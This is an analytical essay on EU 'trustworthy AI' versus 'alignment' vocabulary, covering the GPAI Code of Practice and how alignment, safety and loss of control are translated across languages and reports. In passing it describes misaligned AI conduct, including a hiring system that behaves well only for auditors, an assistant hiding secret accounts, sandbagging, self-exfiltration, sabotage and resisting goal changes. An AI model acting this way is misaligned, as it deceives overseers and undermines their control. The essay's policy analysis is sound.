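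The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment for developers of the most advanced models. These developers must divide responsibility for risk into four roles, so that the regulator knows whom to contact if something goes wrong: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

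Jha and colleagues object that an auditor would not know what to look for when checking "alignment with human intent", which supports this preference. But the European list isn't fully checkable either, since fairness is one of its seven requirements and experts disagree about how to measure it. Rules that favour what outsiders can check may also lead companies to neglect what outsiders can't, including the hidden aim in the hiring example. The argument is a good reason to write duties for people but a weaker reason to leave alignment out of them, since a law could require developers to look for misalignment and report what they find.

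### Emptiness, red lines and trust in machines

Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that "trustworthy AI" is an "empty signifier", the label that Varshney and colleagues gave "alignment". But Stamboliev and Christiaens follow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau in using the label for a term that has meaning but stays open, so that lawyers, ethicists and companies can all support it, each with their own idea of what it requires. They compare "trustworthy AI" to "sustainability", which can unite people who want green growth with people who want less growth.

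They think that industry gets the better of this coalition, and give three reasons from a close reading of the guidelines:

- Ethics comes second. Companies develop AI and ethicists then deal with the damage, like a "fire extinguisher". Whether to build a system at all is hardly up for discussion.
- The guidelines discuss conflicts between ethical principles but not conflicts between ethics and profit. With Amazon's hiring tool, the conflict was between fairness and cheap screening.
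- The checklist for assessing a system addresses a "you" who can only be a manager. Asking whether "you" assessed "your data sets" makes little sense to a job applicant.

The second point is the most convincing, because a company choosing between fairness and cost gets little help from a list of principles that mentions only fairness. The third seems weaker, because managers can change the system and are therefore a natural audience for the checklist. Stamboliev and Christiaens also concede that ethics has some authority in the guidelines, that theirs is a partial reading of one document, and that the expert group had no power to write binding rules. The later Act partly addresses the first point by banning several uses.

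Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and former member of the expert group, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, members from industry objected, and the final text contained only milder "critical concerns". He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

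One red line has since become law, as Article 5 of the Act prohibits some forms of social scoring. But the Act doesn't cover military AI, and it doesn't ban AI that people can't control, which is the red line closest to alignment. If Metzinger's account is right, the group considered this worry in 2018 and chose to omit it.

Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had made a similar case in a 2018 essay for the United Nations University, arguing that trust is a relationship between peers and that AI is something companies make and sell. She concluded that we should hold the companies accountable instead of trusting the product. On this view, calling machines trustworthy may help a vendor blame the software.

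There are two replies to Bryson. First, people call a ladder trustworthy and mean only that it will hold, and the guidelines apply the word to the people involved as well as to the technology. Second, the change of title from "Trusted" to "Trustworthy" suggests that the group didn't want people simply to trust AI. Neither reply removes Bryson's practical worry, because a customer who sees "trustworthy" on a brochure may not ask who is liable.

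The objection is weakest for the systems that alignment researchers fear most. A bookkeeping assistant that opens secret accounts and keeps the monthly reports looking normal behaves more like an embezzler than like a broken ladder, which can't betray anyone, so "untrustworthy" seems the right word for it.

### Five countries, six shared words

Governments outside the EU also speak of trustworthy AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared official guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Six terms appeared in the guidance of all five countries: accountability, explainability or understandability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

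The countries define these terms differently, disagreeing, for example, about what makes an AI system fair and who is accountable for an accident. CSET thinks the differences are large enough to hinder sharing technology. It calls this the "Inigo Montoya Problem", after the character in the film *The Princess Bride* who suspects that a companion misunderstands a word he keeps using. The problem also exists within governments, since the American departments of energy and defence have ethics frameworks that don't match.

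The six shared terms do not include "safety", although the American list does. That list, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes trustworthy AI as safe, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, fair, accountable and transparent, and valid and reliable. Unlike the seven European requirements, it has no separate heading for human oversight or the environment. An American and a European official could therefore agree that AI should be trustworthy but have different lists in mind. A joint EU–US glossary was meant to reduce this problem.

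### How common the term is

In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani measured how often the EU uses such phrases. They wrote a program that collected more than 500 documents from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Each document dated from January 2018 to April 2025 and contained at least one of 15 terms.

| Term | Documents |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 149 |
| Human-centric AI | 65 |
| AI regulation | 60 |
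| Ethical AI | 53 |

"Trustworthy AI" was clearly the most common term, and its use peaked in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Only about 15% to 20% of its appearances were in legal acts, and even that share may be too high, because Deoda and Natani count proposals for directives as legal acts. The rest were in preparatory texts such as reports and opinions, so it seems the phrase is used more to explain European law than in the law itself.

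Deoda and Natani infer concentration from the 71% of "trustworthy AI" documents that date from 2020 to 2024, but an even spread would have given almost the same figure, because those five years make up 69% of the period they studied. If they searched for exact phrases, they would have missed "human-centric AI" in the EU's standard formula, "human-centric and trustworthy AI", and their count of 65 for that term would be too low. They did not include "alignment" among their 15 terms, so the study doesn't measure how much less common it is.

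In a second study, *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) examined fewer documents in more depth. They chose eight texts: four by the expert group, the AI Act, two sets of Commission guidelines and the Code of Practice. They split each text into sentences and used BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings, to sort them into 227 clusters. Two experts in EU policy then named the clusters independently, discussed their choices and arrived at 100 themes. About 14% of the clusters made too little sense to name.

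Before the Act, the main themes were ethical AI, data governance and risks, especially to vulnerable groups. Afterwards, enforcement, documentation and the division of duties between companies received more attention, while the environment and the future of work received less.

This fits an account of ethical principles turning into law. It is weaker evidence that European priorities changed, because all four earlier texts are advice from one expert group, while the later ones are a law and instructions for complying with it. We would expect a law to include more about enforcement, whatever the legislators' priorities. The finding on the environment is more informative, because legislators could have written environmental duties and apparently gave them little space. It also means that attention to the environment, one of the clearest advantages of "trustworthy AI" over "alignment", is stronger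 in the guidelines than in the rules.

### Misalignment in the Code of Practice

The Act's drafters added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The most capable models face stricter rules on "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the market or society. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. CSET describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

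The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) still gives the overall aim as "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. An appendix lists model tendencies that could lead to systemic risk, starting with "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)".

The drafters distinguish intent from values, which many English speakers don't. They use fundamental rights as their example of values, which is a European answer to the question of which values count. Other senses of "alignment" have their own entries.

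| Sense of "alignment" | Nearest entry in the Code |
|---|---|
| Task reliability | "Lack of performance reliability" |
| Social judiciousness | Discriminatory bias; misalignment with human values |
| Takeover avoidance | Power-seeking; harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals |
| Training step | Fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests |

This meets much of Jha and colleagues' complaint about the Act, since the Code lists bias and the ability to self-replicate separately.

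Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and name misalignment as one possible cause. Signatories have to imagine how loss of control might happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce the risk and assess it again before going ahead.

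The Code also covers the hiring system that behaves well only for auditors. Its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, and signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to make such "sandbagging" less likely. They must also give outside evaluators access to the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and to a version with the fewest safety measures. Security staff must treat the model as a possible insider threat that might copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work.

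Developers still choose most of what a model is aligned to, but they must tell the EU's AI Office which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse to do.

The gap between the two vocabularies is therefore closing for the most advanced models, at least on paper. It seems to have helped that "trustworthy AI" is an open term. European officials could add misalignment to what it covers without renaming anything, much as Chinese officials added loss of control to ānquán.

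The gap is wider in practice. Signatories must define risk levels by what a model can do, but they only "may" include what it tends to do. A developer could therefore measure whether its model can evade oversight without measuring whether it tends to. Developers also set their own limits for acceptable risk, though they must justify them. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, not the systems that other companies build with them, so the furniture company's hiring tool would benefit only if it were built on one of those models.

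*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in another way that they do. Even a model a company never releases may fall under the rules, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). This matters for loss of control because a model could cause harm inside a laboratory before the company releases it.

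Policymakers may also agree on the phrase "loss of control" more than on its meaning. The Code and several American bills use the phrase, but Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says policymakers lack a shared understanding of it that they could act on.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, a small team for inspecting the world's most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

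In September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that providers should "get their advanced models under control" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the news agency AFP). In these remarks Regnier asked for control rather than for trustworthy or aligned AI, and a Chinese official could have made the same demand using the word *kěkòng* ("controllable").

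## The word in German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic and other languages

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which discusses the risks of general-purpose models, refers in English to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Act exists in all 24 official EU languages, so we can compare how translators rendered this phrase.

The translators worked from English, but all the versions have equal legal force. If two differ, judges compare the versions and consider the purpose of the rule. The quotations here come from the versions the Council had ready in May 2024, a month before the legislators signed the Act.

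### One phrase in five languages

In German, the European Parliament and Council (2024) use *Ausrichtung auf menschliche Absicht*, "orientation towards human intention". The verb *ausrichten*, which is also used for pointing a satellite dish, suggests aiming, whereas the Chinese *duìqí* suggests straightening a margin.

The French version from the European Parliament and Council (2024), *alignement sur l'intention humaine*, looks closest to the English, but the preposition *sur* ("on") makes it a little more definite about which side adjusts to the other. A French shop that lowers its price to match a rival's *s'aligne sur* the rival, whose price stays the same. In the French phrase, human intention is likewise fixed, and the AI has to adjust to it.

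The Italian text of the European Parliament and Council (2024) uses *allineamento con l'intento umano*, which matches the English "alignment with human intent" word for word.

In recital 110, the European Parliament and Council's *Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the Spanish version of the AI Act, translates "alignment" as *armonización con la intención humana*, "harmonization with human intention", rather than using either of the obvious nouns, *alineación* and *alineamiento*. In EU law, harmonization usually means making national rules alike, and the Act's Spanish title includes *normas armonizadas*, "harmonized rules". A Spanish lawyer reading the recital will therefore have seen the word many times before, but only applied to laws or standards.

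The Polish version, also from the European Parliament and Council (2024), uses *dostosowanie się do zamiaru człowieka*, "adapting oneself to the intention of a human being". The reflexive *się* suggests that the AI does the adapting. The English doesn't specify who does it, and most alignment researchers would say the developers do.

The same Polish verb appears in recital 128, which covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale and automatically adapt how they work. There it describes changes that don't require a new assessment, provided the developer planned them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A Polish reader could wonder whether an AI that "adapts itself" to people's intentions was trained to do so before release or picks up its owner's habits in use.

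The preposition affects who seems to adapt to whom. German *auf*, French *sur* and Polish *do* all suggest that the AI adapts to people. Italian and Spanish *con* ("with") makes it easier to read both sides as adapting, and "harmonization" makes it easiest, since two countries that harmonize their plugs may both have to change them. Sun and Wang, who find a balance between people and AI in the word duìqí, could make their argument more easily in Spanish than in French. But the rest of the sentence is about problems of control, so no sensible reader would conclude that people should change their intentions to suit the AI.

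The Spanish sentence also blurs the contrast between deliberate harm and accidents. In English, the misuse is "intentional" and the control problems are "unintended". In Spanish, the control problems are *no deseados* ("unwanted"), which is true of almost any control problem, so the reader has to infer that these are the accidental ones.

Literal back-translation can also exaggerate differences. French normally puts an article before an abstract noun, so *l'intention humaine* is no more specific than the English "human intention" about whose intention counts. Translating it back as "the human intention" wrongly suggests that humanity has only one.

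### Did the translators recognize a technical term?

The Spanish translator probably did not treat "alignment" as a technical term. In recital 12, the English version asks for a definition of AI that is "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". The Spanish version has *armonizarlo*, "harmonize it", and uses the same verb in recital 110. The translator seems to have taken an ordinary word for agreement between documents and applied it to machines in recital 110.

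Other parts of recital 110 suggest that some translators were not specialists in AI risk. In the passage about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the English text mentions lower "barriers to entry", meaning that AI might make it easier for someone to build a weapon. The Polish text has *bariery wejścia na rynek*, "barriers to entering the market". For the "exploitation" of software vulnerabilities, the German text has *Ausbeutung*, a word Germans normally use for exploiting workers or mines.

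The English was not easy to translate either, because it refers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", which probably lacks a comma after "design". The German, Spanish and Polish translators listed design and acquisition as separate activities. The Italian translator took the English literally and wrote about acquiring designs, and the French translator left design out. The punctuation caused as much variation between the translations as the word "alignment" did, though a court would have little trouble seeing what the legislators meant.

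Several other AI terms also vary across the five versions.

| English | German | French | Spanish | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | *Betreiber* (operator) | *déployeur* (deployer) | *responsable del despliegue* (person responsible for deployment) | *deployer* | *podmiot stosujący* (entity that applies) |
| Fine-tuning | *Feinabstimmung* (fine tuning) | *réglage fin* (fine adjustment) | *realización de ajustes* (making adjustments) | *perfezionamento* (perfecting) | *dostrajanie* (tuning) |
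| Guardrails | *Leitplanken* (crash barriers) | *garde-fous* (railings) | *salvaguardias* (safeguards) | *misure protettive* (protective measures) | *zabezpieczenia* (safeguards) |
| Adversarial testing | *Angriffstests* (attack tests) | *essais contradictoires* (adversarial trials) | *pruebas de simulación de adversarios* (tests simulating adversaries) | *test contraddittorio* (adversarial test) | *testy kontradyktoryjne* (adversarial tests) |
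| Chatbot | *Chatbot* | *dialogueur* (one who converses) | *chatbot* | *chatbot* | *chatbot* |

No language treats every English term the same way. Italian borrows "deployer" unchanged but translates "alignment". Polish borrows "AI" and "chatbot", but its translation of "alignment" is the least literal after the Spanish. French replaces "chatbot", as one might expect given France's strict language policy, yet *déployeur* copies the construction of the English word. General attitudes to English therefore don't reliably predict how a language treats a particular term.

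Some of these choices could mislead a newcomer more than "harmonization" does. Italian translates fine-tuning, one of the training steps that developers call alignment, as "perfecting". That word fits badly if, for example, a company fine-tunes a bookkeeping assistant to pay suppliers late. French lawyers use *contradictoire* for proceedings in which both sides get a hearing, so *essais contradictoires* might make them picture a courtroom, when the drafters meant people deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. The Italian translator may have foreseen this confusion, because the Italian text adds the English term in brackets.

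### Terms that move closer together or further apart

A translation can also change how "alignment" relates to the terms around it. German translates the EU's term "human-centric" as *auf den Menschen ausgerichtet*, "oriented towards people". *Ausgerichtet* shares its root with *Ausrichtung*, "alignment", so two ideas that look unrelated in English look like versions of one idea in German. Both are about orienting AI towards something, either people or what people intend.

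German readers could easily confuse alignment with human-centric AI, although a system can follow human intent without being human-centric. For example, a developer might supply an employer with a system that reads employees' emotions from their faces, exactly as the employer intends, but few people would call it human-centric. German also has *menschenzentriert*, "human-centred", which avoids this confusion.

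French and Spanish use different words for "alignment" and "human-centric", which is *axée sur l'humain* ("centred on the human") in French and *centrada en el ser humano* in Spanish. The Polish phrase for "human-centric", *zorientowana na człowieka* ("oriented towards the human being"), is close in meaning to the German *Ausrichtung*, but the Polish word for alignment refers to adapting, so the two Polish terms don't overlap.

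The Italian for "human-centric" is *antropocentrica*, as in the European Commission's *Proposta Digital Omnibus Commissione UE 20 novembre 2025* (2025). Environmental philosophers often use the English cognate, "anthropocentric", to criticize people who think that only humans matter, and the Italian word can have this tone too. This makes it a slightly awkward label for a policy whose original guidelines also asked developers to consider the environment.

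"Trustworthy" loses more in translation than "human-centric" does. The Spanish text of the Act usually translates it as *fiable*, and recital 110 uses the related noun *fiabilidad* for the "reliability" of a model. The Italian text uses *affidabilità* for both "reliability" in recital 110 and "trustworthiness" in recital 123. The German text keeps the two separate, with *Zuverlässigkeit* for "reliability" and *Vertrauenswürdigkeit* for "trustworthiness".

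An AI assistant that deliberately pays small timber yards three months late, and never makes a mistake, is reliable, but the yards would not call it trustworthy. A Spanish reader could take *IA fiable* to mean only that the AI is reliable. The difference in meaning is smaller in practice, because Spaniards and Italians also use *fiable* and its Italian equivalent for people they can trust. The Spanish translator used a stronger phrase once, in recital 8, where "trustworthy" became *digna de confianza*, "worthy of trust".

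Terms for fairness also vary. In German, "model fairness" is *Modellgerechtigkeit*, which sounds like "model justice". Polish uses *bezstronność*, "impartiality", the opposite of *stronniczość*, "bias", which makes fairness sound like only the absence of bias. A hiring system that marks down every applicant with a career gap is impartial in a sense, but people who took time off to care for a relative might still think it unfair.

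For bias, German has *Verzerrungen* ("distortions") and Spanish has *sesgos* ("skews"), both of which a statistician could measure. French and Italian have *préjugés* and *pregiudizi* ("prejudices"), terms normally applied to people. A French reader may therefore picture a model with bad opinions and a German reader one with bad data, though engineers would often look for the same fault in both cases.

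The English text of the Act may suggest whose intentions matter in alignment, a clue that most of the other language versions lose. The Act relies heavily on the term "intended purpose", meaning the use for which a provider intends a system, so English readers may take "human intent" in recital 110 to mean the provider's intent. The German term for "intended purpose" is *Zweckbestimmung*, the Spanish and Italian terms mean "foreseen purpose", and the Polish *przeznaczenie* can also mean "destiny". None of these resembles the word for intent in the same language's recital 110.

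It isn't obvious that the clue is a good one. In recital 12, the legislators warn that an AI system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. This is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, though the legislators don't use the word "alignment". Readers in every language get this warning, so they can understand the problem even if the wording of recital 110 puzzles them.

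### Ordinary usage in German, French and Spanish

The Act is weak evidence of what people in these countries call alignment among themselves, because legal translators, not AI researchers, translated it. German writers on AI often keep the English word, as *das Alignment*. They can also use *Ausrichtung*, an everyday word for the layout of a page, the direction a roof faces or a party's political leanings.

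The German *Ausrichtung* has one advantage over the Chinese duìqí, because the prefix in *Fehlausrichtung* ("misalignment") implies an error, just as "mis-" does. The Chinese 不对齐 only means "not aligned". The prefixes in the French *désalignement* and the Spanish *desalineación* suggest that something has gone out of line, but not necessarily that anyone made a mistake.

French uses its existing word *alignement*, which English borrowed as "alignment" in the eighteenth century, and adds the technical meaning to it. In Rodríguez González and Knospe's classification, this is a semantic calque, like the German *Maus* for a computer mouse. This may help people who want to keep English words out of French, because *alignement*, unlike "chatbot", doesn't look foreign and so needs no replacement. It may also make the new meaning harder to notice, because French readers already use *alignement* for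 buildings that stand in a straight row along a street and for politicians who follow another country's position.

Spanish can use either *alineación* or *alineamiento*, which both mean lining things up. *Alineación* is also a football team's starting line-up, and *alineación indebida*, literally "improper alignment", is the offence of fielding an ineligible player, though context will normally rule out the football meanings. *Alineamiento* is more common in politics, where countries that joined neither Cold War bloc practised *no alineamiento*. It therefore suggests taking sides, which duìqí does not. Neither Spanish word sounds especially dangerous.

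### Japanese and Arabic

Japanese borrows the English word as アライメント (*araimento*), written in katakana, the script used for most foreign words. The AI Alignment Network, a Japanese nonprofit for alignment research, transliterates its English name as AIアライメントネットワーク. Drivers may know *araimento* as the term for wheel alignment.

Japanese could also have used the native words 整合 (*seigō*), meaning consistency or fit between things, or 調整 (*chōsei*), meaning adjustment. *Seigō* would have described the result and *chōsei* the work of achieving it, while the loanword can refer to either. Readers who don't know the English word can infer less from the loanword than Chinese readers can from *duìqí*, in which they can at least see "level".

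Translators into Arabic have to choose which part of the English meaning to keep. محاذاة (*muḥādhāh*) means lining things up and is the word for aligning text in a word processor, so it would suggest much the same image to Arabic readers as *duìqí*. مواءمة (*muwāʾamah*) means bringing things into agreement, which is closer to the Spanish "harmonization", and officials use it for matching a national plan to international goals. These definitions don't establish which word Arabic-speaking researchers prefer.

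### One word for safety and security

Like the Chinese ānquán, German *Sicherheit*, French *sécurité*, Spanish *seguridad*, Italian *sicurezza* and Polish *bezpieczeństwo* all cover both safety and security, though English speakers sometimes treat this double meaning as peculiar to Chinese. DigiChina's translators needed a slash to put ānquán into English, whereas a German translator could have used *Sicherheit* alone.

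Recital 110 contains "public health and safety", "public and economic security" and "model security". All five translations use a single noun for "safety" and "security" in these phrases. The English text lists public safety and public security as separate concerns, but in Spanish both are *seguridad pública*, so the list appears to repeat itself. The context helps a little to distinguish them, since the first comes after major accidents and the second after democratic processes.

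The ambiguity could matter more in recital 115, on protecting the most capable models. The English text lists "circumvention of safety measures" alongside cyberattacks and theft. An AI engineer would probably think of someone tricking a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse to give. The Spanish text uses *medidas de seguridad*, and next to cyberattacks and theft, an engineer may well think of passwords and firewalls instead. A company that then protected only its servers would have failed to guard against such tricks. The Act's other testing requirements should catch this omission, but the English is clearer about why both kinds of protection are necessary.

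*Seguridad* has an even wider range of meanings. *Seguridad jurídica* is legal certainty, which the Act is meant to give companies. *Seguridad alimentaria* translates "food safety" in recital 4, but Spaniards also use it for food security, which means having enough to eat. The adjective *segura*, applied to AI, translates "safe" in recital 3 and "secure" in recital 8.

Compounds often make the intended meaning clear, as they do in Chinese. *Ciberseguridad*, *Cybersicherheit* and *cyberbezpieczeństwo* can only mean cybersecurity. Even so, the Polish translator of recital 110 rendered "offensive cyber capabilities" as "offensive capabilities in the field of cybersecurity", which makes attacks on networks sound like a form of protection. The German text uses *Betriebssicherheitsmaßnahmen* for "operational security measures", although Germans know *Betriebssicherheit* mainly from rules on safe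 equipment at work.

The French word *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security". The French name of Canada's AI Safety Institute, *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, could therefore be translated back into English as the "Canadian AI Security Institute". In February 2025, Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which English-speaking commentators could read as a shift from accidents and bias towards crime and national security. A French newspaper could have called it the *institut de sécurité de l'IA* both before and after the renaming, so its readers would have needed an explanation to notice the change.

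French has a second word, *sûreté*, alongside *sécurité*, but different industries distinguish the two differently. In aviation, *sécurité* means protection against accidents and *sûreté* means protection against attacks. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means protection against accidents. An AI institute that adopted the distinction would have to explain which convention it was following.

Arabic and Japanese can separate safety from security more easily. Arabic has سلامة (*salāmah*) for safety and أمن (*amn*) for security, as in the Arabic name of the UN Security Council. Japanese has 安全 (*anzen*), written with the same characters as ānquán, but usually uses the English loanword セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) for computer security. The name of Japan's AI Safety Institute, AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, also borrows "safety" from English instead of using *anzen*.

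| Language | Words for "alignment" | Literal meaning | "Safety" | "Security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Ausrichtung*; *Alignment* | Orientation; loanword | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit* |
| French | *alignement* | Alignment, putting in a row | *sécurité* | *sécurité* |
| Spanish | *armonización* (AI Act); *alineación*, *alineamiento* | Harmonization; lining up | *seguridad* | *seguridad* |
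| Italian | *allineamento* | Lining up | *sicurezza* | *sicurezza* |
| Polish | *dostosowanie się* (AI Act) | Adapting oneself | *bezpieczeństwo* | *bezpieczeństwo* |
| Japanese | アライメント (*araimento*) | Loanword | *anzen*; *sēfuti* | *sekyuriti* (computers) |
| Arabic | *muḥādhāh*; *muwāʾamah* (possible translations) | Placing in line; bringing into agreement | *salāmah* | *amn* |

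## What happens to the term in translated reports and statements

At a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Independent experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio have written the resulting reports. The UK government published the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024 and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in January 2025.

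The UK government published summaries of both in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official UN languages other than English. It published the full reports only in English, so an official who doesn't read English depends on 10 or 15 pages by unnamed translators. In 2025, the government added the translations to its website on 18 February, a week after the Paris summit where the experts presented the report.

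A difference between two versions is harmless if an official would learn the same thing from either. The translation is ambiguous if it also allows a wrong reading, and misleading if the wrong reading is the natural one.

### General-purpose AI or AGI?

The reports are about general-purpose AI, a category that already included the chatbots on sale in 2024. The 2024 Chinese summary translates this term as 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng), which is also the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people in all areas.

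The translation is defensible word by word, since 通用 means "all-purpose" or "in general use" and is the "General" in the Chinese name of General Motors. But writers were already using the phrase to mean AGI.

| Chinese (2024) | If the reader thinks of general-purpose AI | If the reader thinks of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能会给个人和公众的安全与福祉带来严重风险 | General-purpose AI can bring serious risks to the safety and well-being of individuals and the public | AGI will bring serious risks to the safety and well-being of individuals and the public |
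| 目前的通用人工智能缺乏构成这种风险的能力 | Current general-purpose AI lacks the ability to pose this risk | Current AGI lacks the ability to pose this risk |
| 几家开发通用人工智能的领先公司正押注“规模化” | Several leading companies developing general-purpose AI are betting on "scaling" | Several leading companies developing AGI are betting on "scaling" |

The first sentence, a heading, turns a claim about today's systems into a forecast. The verb 会 (huì) can mean either "can" or "will", so a reader who has AGI in mind has no grammatical reason to choose "can". The risks listed under the heading include scams and non-consensual fake pornography, which were already common. An official who skimmed the headings could conclude that the danger begins when AGI arrives, and put off regulation until then. The Spanish heading uses *puede plantear* ("can pose"), which is much harder to read as a forecast.

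The second sentence, about loss of control, is wrong in the opposite direction. A reader of "current AGI" would conclude that AGI already exists and that people can control it. According to the next sentence, efforts to build 通用自主人工智能, "general autonomous AI", might lead to loss of control if they succeed, which makes AGI sound like the harmless predecessor of something worse.

The third sentence is true on both readings, since several of these companies do say they are trying to build AGI. A reader who has misunderstood the term could read it without noticing anything odd.

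The summary defines 通用人工智能 near the beginning as AI that can carry out a variety of tasks, and later mentions models that hold conversations and write short computer programs, abilities that fall well short of AGI. The term is therefore merely ambiguous to someone who reads the summary from the start, but it is misleading to someone who sees a single sentence on a slide or in a newspaper.

In a paragraph on how hard it is to assess the effects on society, the translator twice used a better term, 通用型人工智能, which adds the character 型 ("type"). The Chinese summary of 2025 uses this form almost throughout and once adds the English "General-purpose AI" in brackets, but the old term still appears in a graph caption and in a sentence about the technology's benefits. The new form is an improvement, but only for readers who notice the extra character and realize it is deliberate. Many will probably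 take the two forms for variants of the same word.

"General-purpose AI" was easier to translate into other languages. The Spanish summary, the UK government's *Informe científico internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, uses *IA de uso general*, "AI of general use", which is hard to confuse with *inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish for AGI. The Arabic summary of 2025 normally uses "AI of general purposes" but once drops "purposes", leaving الذكاء الاصطناعي العام الحالي, "current general AI", which is the usual Arabic name for AGI plus the word "current". Few readers would picture a superhuman machine, because the sentence warns that such AI may be unreliable and the next one cites wrong medical or legal advice as an example.

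The confusion also occurs outside Chinese translations. In the English version of its article on the second full report, the German news site heise online explained general-purpose AI as "models and systems of general artificial intelligence" (heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)).

### Alignment without the word

Neither Chinese summary uses duìqí, and the Spanish one has no word for alignment either. The nearest idea in 2024 is the difficulty of getting systems to behave reliably as intended, which the experts list among the technical factors that make many risks worse. In 2025 they ask how to design general-purpose AI to behave reliably.

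| Version | Wording | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 2024 | 可靠地按照预期运行 | Run reliably according to expectations |
| Spanish, 2024 | *se comporten de forma fiable según lo previsto* | Behave reliably as foreseen |
| Chinese, 2025 | 以使其行为可靠 | So that its behaviour is reliable |
| Arabic, 2025 | ليتصرف بصورة موثوقة | To behave reliably |

Since the language versions agree so closely, the translators probably didn't remove anything. The experts described the problem in plain words and left the technical term out of these passages. A minister may be better off with the description, which needs no glossary. But it describes alignment as what Jha and colleagues call task reliability, and doesn't mention human values. A minister who later met duìqí in a scientists' statement might not connect it with this description.

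The Chinese and Spanish phrases of 2024 shift the meaning slightly from what people intend towards what they predict. If the furniture company's bookkeeping assistant pays the timber yards late every December, the owner will come to expect it without having intended it. But speakers of both languages also say that a plan went "as foreseen" when they mean that it went as it should, so the difference is harmless in practice.

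### Loss of control

All the translators rendered "loss of control" well, as 失控 (shīkòng) in Chinese, *pérdida de control* in Spanish and فقدان السيطرة (*fuqdān al-sayṭara*) in Arabic. The translation problems are in the surrounding sentences.

The Chinese version says that current systems lack the ability to pose this risk (see the table of readings). The UK government's Spanish version reports broad agreement that *la concepción* (the design) of current systems does not pose it. The Spanish wording implies that a more powerful system of the same design ought to be safe too, while the Chinese allows that the same kind of system could become dangerous as it improves. The Chinese and Arabic summaries of 2025 also refer to missing abilities, so the Spanish is almost certainly a mistake. The next sentence makes this less misleading, because it warns that autonomous systems now under development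 could lead to loss of control.

A second Spanish mistake gives equally false reassurance. The experts explain that developers have made rapid progress by using ever more resources to train new models. The Spanish version translates "train" as *poner a prueba*, "put to the test", which could lead a regulator to believe that companies devote more resources to testing every year. The next sentence mentions the computing power used for training, so a careful reader could work out that there was a mistake.

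The definition of "loss of control" changed between editions. In 2024, it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they were clearly causing harm. In 2025, it meant that one or more systems had come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The Chinese and Arabic versions of the 2025 edition both use the new definition, so the experts decided on the change.

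They diverge on how likely experts think loss of control is in the next few years.

| Group of experts | Arabic, 2025 | Chinese, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical | غير معقول (unreasonable) | 不太可能发生 (not very likely to happen) |
| Most worried | محتمل الحدوث (likely to occur) | 有可能发生 (might happen) |
| In between | احتمالية متواضعة (modest probability) | 可能性适中 (moderate likelihood) |

The Chinese version makes the two extremes sound similar. Someone who thinks an event "might happen" and someone who thinks it "not very likely" could both put the chance at 10%, so the sentence gives opinions that hardly differ as examples of great disagreement. Each phrase is only slightly inaccurate, but an official who read only this version would underestimate how worried some of the experts are.

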